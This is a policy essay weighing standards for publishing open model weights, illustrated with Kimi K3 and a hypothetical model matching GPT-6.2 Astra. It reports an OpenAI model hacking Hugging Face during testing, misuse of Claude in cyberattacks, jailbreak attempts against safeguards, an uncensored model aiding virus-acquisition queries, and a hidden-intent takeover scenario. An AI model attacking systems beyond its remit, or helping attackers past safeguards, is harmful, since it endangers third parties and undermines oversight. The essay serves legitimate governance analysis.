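Several writers have compared AI with something that spread before anyone understood its effects. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, likened badly used AI in health care to asbestos, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2020). Doctorow (2026), in *Code is a liability (not an asset)*, also uses asbestos as a comparison for AI-written software, which he expects to burden the companies that rely on it. An essay in GeekWire compares AI to an ecosystem with invasive species and tipping points, and argues against treating it as an ordinary product.

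The most detailed comparison is with PFAS. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how DuPont suppressed its evidence, and argues that some harms from AI may also build up unnoticed, as when a hiring program consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower. In the 1970s, American agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same chemical studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. They had also been mixing the question of how dangerous a substance is with the question of how much danger to accept. A 1983 National Research Council report, known as the Red Book, separated the two. The essay's main proposal is to do the same for AI, since a developer that picks its own test may settle the result in advance.

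The procedure carries over to open weights better than the idea of a dose does. PFOA harms people who drink it even if nobody intends harm, and the harm increases with exposure. With a published model, one hostile user may do more damage than millions of ordinary users. The essay also notes other limits to the comparison: the number of chemicals is reasonably finite, a small change to a model can alter how safe it is, and restrictions on AI raise free expression questions that industrial chemicals do not.

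Other researchers have borrowed methods from these fields. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) draws on public health and climate change for principles about when to regulate AI and how much risk should trigger regulation.

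Kevin Esvelt, who helped propose gene drives, also co-authored a study of open model weights, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). Participants tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and a version of an open model that did not refuse requests gave some of them nearly all the key information. But the study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure how much the model added.

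*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that a comparison between two fields can also be useful because of their differences, which can reveal, for example, which measures would not work for AI. This responds to the usual objection that the two fields are too different, which critics have often raised about comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. It is a good response as long as someone checks the differences one by one.

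### How weights differ from the older hazards

Most of the harm feared from open weights requires a person who wants to cause it, whereas a cane toad poisons quolls without anybody's help. This favours release to some extent, because governments can punish attackers and other companies can refuse to supply them. But it also makes ordinary use a poor guide to the danger. If a model has ten million users and one in a million wants to attack somebody, the regulator has to worry about ten people, and the good behaviour of the rest is little evidence about them. Attackers, unlike toads, also search for whatever the tests missed. Tests for model weights should therefore be stricter than tests for introduced species, even if the default is more lenient.

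Models also become outdated within months, which is more a reason to decide quickly than a reason to release or refuse. A three-month delay takes up a quarter of the useful life of a model that people will replace within a year, but a much smaller share for a gene drive that would work for decades. But open models trail closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months, so a three-month delay would also give defenders much more time to prepare.

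Refusing to release a model prevents little if a rival has already published an equally capable one, just as banning imports of a weed does little once it grows all over the country. This favours releasing models that match what is already public, but being cautious about the first open model to reach a new level of danger, because its release makes that ability available to everybody.

Open weights have broader benefits than a new garden shrub, so wrongly blocking their release does more harm. AISI notes that users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, and that no company can change or withdraw the model they depend on. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages and professions that commercial developers neglect, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

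But much of the benefit remains if the developer keeps the weights private and offers the model online. In the plant example with a base rate of 2 percent, refusal was worthwhile if a weed did at least 5.4 times as much harm as a harmless plant did good. Suppose the same figures applied to models, and online access preserved 80 percent of a harmless model's benefit. Refusing to release the weights would then lose only a fifth of the benefit, so the required ratio would fall to about 1.1. The 80 percent is invented, and online access is worth little to a hospital that is not allowed to send its records abroad. Even so, a regulator should count only the benefits that require publishing the weights.

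Defenders can use a published model against attackers, whereas released cane toads are no help in controlling cane toads. Hugging Face used one when an OpenAI model attacked it, although The Decoder reports that the defence took real effort. This strengthens the case for release where the risk is hacking, because defenders can sometimes repair a flaw within days. It is a much weaker argument where the risk is biological, because a vaccine takes far longer. Even against hacking, defenders can usually get an equally capable closed model months before an open one. Open weights help them most when the closed model refuses a legitimate request, as happened to Hugging Face, or when their data must stay on site.

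### Waiting for demonstrated harm

A standard that requires demonstrated harm works if the harm appears soon and stopping the release then removes the cause. PFOA met neither condition, and published weights fail at least the second. For weights, the standard would allow every model to be released until somebody traced a serious attack to one, and would then bar new models of equal or greater ability.

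The best defence of this approach is *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It predicts a small disaster, or "foreshock", before a large one, because AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The essay argues that governments will ban everything once an AI-assisted attack kills even two people, and that campaigning for a ban before then would use up political support and probably fail. It makes an exception for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready.

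The argument is weakest, as its author acknowledges, if attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. Suppose the help that open models give an attacker doubles every four months. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold improvement then takes about nine doublings, or three years. If people attempt one serious attack a year on average, there is about a 5 percent chance that nobody attempts one in those three years. If they attempt one every five years, the chance is about 55 percent, so there will probably be no warning during that period.

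The real rates are unknown, and the author expects attempts to become more common as they become easier. But an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators trace it to AI. If the government then takes a year to pass a ban, the help available to attackers will have grown another eightfold, and the models that provide it will still be in circulation afterward.

AI can also improve too suddenly for smaller incidents to give warning, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardest simulated network. Demonstrated harm is therefore a reasonable standard for common misuse that starts small, such as fraud, but a poor one for rare catastrophes. Supporters of open weights also have reason to worry about this standard because, as the Centre for Future Generations warns, a single major misuse could turn public opinion against openness altogether.

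### A closed model as the record elsewhere

A plant's record in other countries is among the best predictors of whether it will become a weed. AI models have no directly comparable record, and the nearest equivalent is that of a closed model of equal ability that people have already used for some time.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its closed model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic closed the group's accounts. A developer could not have cut off access this way if the group had been running its own copy of an open model of the same ability.

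A closed model's good record is much weaker evidence, because its developer was refusing some requests and watching for abuse while people used it. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also restricts accounts it considers risky. A closed model with no known misuse is a little like a tree that has never spread from a greenhouse. An older open model is a better comparison, but it has usually been public for only a short time, and nobody can see how people use it privately.

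It is also hard to say which closed model an open-weight model matches. AISI matched GLM-5.2 to different closed models depending on the kind of hacking test. *On Kimi K3* estimates that Moonshot's model is at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six, and suggests that its test scores overstate its ability.

A workable rule would match each model proposed for publication to a closed model, separately for hacking and for biology. Serious misuse of the closed model would be a reason to refuse publication, but a clean record would not count in favor of it. Closed developers would have to share their misuse records with the regulator. They may resist this because the records would also show how well their safeguards work.

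### Dangerous ability as the trait

Some chemicals persist much longer than others, but all published model weights last indefinitely. A rule based on irreversibility alone would therefore treat a small model that writes birthday poems the same as one that can break into a power station's network. Of the traits that the Stockholm Convention checks, only the potential to cause harm varies much between open models, so a standard for model weights should test for dangerous abilities.

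OpenAI already rates its own models in this way. Its "Critical" level for hacking covers a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks that exploit them. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Testers can check for either ability before publication, using the exact files the developer plans to release.

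A model's ability changes when somebody retrains it or connects it to better tools, just as a chemical's half-life depends on test conditions. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and would judge an open model by the most that a well-funded team could get it to do.

A regulator could follow this advice by barring publication of a model's weights if an adapted version, tested without safeguards, can break into a well-protected simulated network with no human help. This limit is well below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a model to succeed against many real systems or devise new kinds of attack. The difference leaves a margin for whatever people add to the model later. For biology, the equivalent limit would be meaningful help to novices, which is harder to test.

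A published limit also gives developers a target. In October 2026 Moonshot said that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did this by cutting hacking data. Chemical manufacturers do something similar when they replace a hazardous ingredient, and regulators have learned to test the replacement. Outsiders should test Moonshot's model too, since OpenAI's attempt to reduce the biology material in gpt-oss made little difference to what the model could do.

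People could argue over even a clear result, as they did after chlorpyrifos met the Stockholm Convention's screening criteria. Officials who find that a model has a dangerous ability will still have to judge how many people would use that ability, and against whom.

### A score with no past cases to check it

Paul Pheloung could test his weed score on hundreds of plants that experts had already rated. A score for AI models can't be tested this way, because nobody has a set of open models known to have caused catastrophes.

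Suppose developers have published 30 highly capable open models and none has led to a catastrophe. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate of catastrophe could still be as high as about 10 percent per release. At that rate, with a test as accurate as the one in the plant example, refusing the models that fail would be worthwhile if a dangerous model did more harm than a harmless one did good. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the harm would have to be more than 111 times the good, so no single cut-off can suit both rates. The 30 models would also be a poor guide to the next one, which will probably be more capable than any of them.

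The ecological indicators that Geist and colleagues propose would need the same kind of check before a regulator could set a cut-off for them. Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones without a calibrated score: green, where the developer publishes the weights; yellow, where it restricts access or releases in stages; and red, where it suspends the release. They recommend choosing the zone through an overall judgement of what the model can do, where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. This avoids false precision where data are missing, but two careful reviewers could easily put the same model in different zones.

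A regulator could still use a score to decide which models need expensive tests. It might add points for hacking skill, knowledge of dangerous biology and safeguards that are easy to remove. A wrong score would then usually lead to an unnecessary test or a missed one, rather than a wrongful ban. The regulator should also record every score and what happened afterwards, including for models that the developer kept private. Australia's score is hard to evaluate partly because the country did not record plants that never established themselves.

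### Online access as a stage

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a gene drive's cage trial is to offer the model online while keeping the weights private. The developer can end this stage at any time. The stage also resembles the real release more closely than a cage trial does, because the developer learns how real people use the same model it intends to publish.

Online access does not reproduce the most dangerous part of publishing the weights, because users normally cannot remove the safeguards and someone planning an attack may avoid a service that keeps records. A developer can fill part of this gap by letting outside testers retrain the model on machines the developer controls. This would resemble testing a split drive, because the testers could study the adapted model without letting it spread.

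A longer stage is also more likely to include an attempt at serious misuse. If users make such an attempt about once every 100 days, an 11-day stage has a 10 percent chance of including one, and a 90-day stage has a 59 percent chance.

For a model with capabilities near those of the best public models, a reasonable rule would start with private tests of the model without its safeguards, followed by about 90 days of online access before the weights are published. Outside teams would try to adapt the model during that time, and everyone would know from the start which results would stop publication. Models well below the public level could skip the online stage. The 90-day figure is a judgement, and the rule makes sense only if someone uses the time to test the model, because waiting alone reveals little about it.

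Of the six standards, this one carries over best, because waiting does relatively little harm and the developer can keep serving customers in the meantime. Its main weakness is the same as for gene drives. However good the earlier stages are, nobody can observe what strangers will do with the files until those people have them.

### Proof of safety by the releaser

Requiring the releaser to prove safety determines who must supply the evidence, so a regulator can combine this requirement with any of the other standards. The main reason for it also applies to AI, because the developer has the weights before anyone else and has the computers and staff to test them.

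No one can literally prove that a model is safe, because tests can rarely rule out a dangerous ability. Drug regulators avoid this problem by specifying which studies they require and which results are good enough. A regulator of AI models could do the same under a rule of "no data, no publication". The developer would have to show that the most dangerous version of the model it could make stayed below stated limits on hacking and biology abilities. The regulator would have to answer by a fixed date.

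REACH shows how such a rule can weaken when companies file incomplete data and nobody examines it closely. DuPont's conduct is a reason to let outsiders choose the tests, even if the developer pays for them. The Red Book's separation of risk assessment from risk management would also help. Testers would report what the model can do, and officials who answer to the public would decide how much danger to accept.

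None of this is common practice yet. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release, and that outsiders could not verify whether either had followed its own safety rules. Shared tests would make release decisions comparable, whichever default a country chose.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Suppose a regulator had to decide in late July 2026 whether Moonshot could publish the weights of Kimi K3. The model had been online for 11 days, and in tests by UK AISI and CAISI it had completed one attack in ten on a weakly defended network.

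Under a demonstrated-harm standard, Moonshot could publish Kimi K3, because nobody had traced a serious attack to an open model of this ability. Judging by the record elsewhere would lead to refusal, because Kimi K3 roughly matched closed models that were newer than the version of Claude attackers had misused in 2025. But refusal on this ground alone seems too harsh, because those attackers were skilled and GLM-5.2, which was not far behind Kimi K3, had been public for over a month.

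Kimi K3's hacking ability appears to fall below the proposed limit, since the model rarely beat even a weakly defended network. That conclusion is provisional because the assessment did not cover an adapted version. Extra training did little for the hacking ability of gpt-oss, but Kimi K3 might respond differently. The assessment also did not cover biology, so it would have satisfied neither the trait standard nor the proof-of-safety standard. The staged approach would also require a longer period online. A score could only have led the regulator to order full tests, which it would have wanted anyway.

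The best decision would probably have been to delay several weeks for the missing tests, then publish if they found nothing worse. Customers could have kept using the model online.

### An open model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer wants to publish a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, and that no other open model comes close. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs on AISI's hardest network. If those runs were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate there is at least 78 percent. At $168 per run, an attacker could try 1,000 networks once each for $168,000.

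AISI's network was more realistic than a contrived puzzle, although real targets would often be harder because many have active defenders. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports that the designers had analysed likely threats to the network and that its security design had gone through a review. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of the slightly older model, GPT-6 Astra, on real software and hardware. It solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. OpenAI's own early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

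The proposed limit on dangerous ability would clearly block the release of this model's weights. The model would fail the private tests at the start of the staged approach, so the developer could at most offer it online with strong safeguards. The developer could not prove that the model stays below the limit, because AISI's result for an equally capable model suggests that it does not. An OpenAI model also hacked Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI says that model was not Astra, but it was presumably less capable, so its attack is a warning about a stronger one.

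Only the demonstrated-harm standard would let the developer publish without further questions, because nobody could have traced an attack to an open model that did not yet exist. The standard would allow publication even if every test showed that the model could break into most company networks.

### Where the verdicts agree

| Standard | Kimi K3 | Open model equal to GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking | Fact that decides |
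|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm | Publish | Publish | No known serious attack traced to an open model of that ability |
| Record elsewhere | Refuse | Refuse | Serious incidents with closed models that were probably less capable |
| Dangerous ability | Delay | Refuse | One success in ten on a weakly defended network, with biology untested; 12 out of 12 on a well-protected one |
| Scored cut-off | No verdict; test fully | No verdict; test fully | No past catastrophes with which to set a cut-off |
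| Staged testing | Delay | Online access only | Eleven days online and no test of an adapted version; failure in the private tests |
| Proof of safety | Delay | Refuse | Missing tests; a test result above the limit |

Three of the standards require much the same missing tests for Kimi K3, so the practical disagreement is over a delay of weeks or months. For the more capable model, the disagreement is over whether everyone should permanently have such a tool. Although one model is far more dangerous than the other, demonstrated harm and the record elsewhere each give the same result for both. The standards that distinguish between them all depend on testing the model itself.

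Each refusal assumes that no equally capable open model is already public. The regulator should reconsider if a rival publishes one, or if later tests show that ordinary companies' defences can withstand the model. If open models keep their recent pace, a refusal in December 2026 might give defenders only three to six more months to prepare. After AISI's results came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, Constantin reports.
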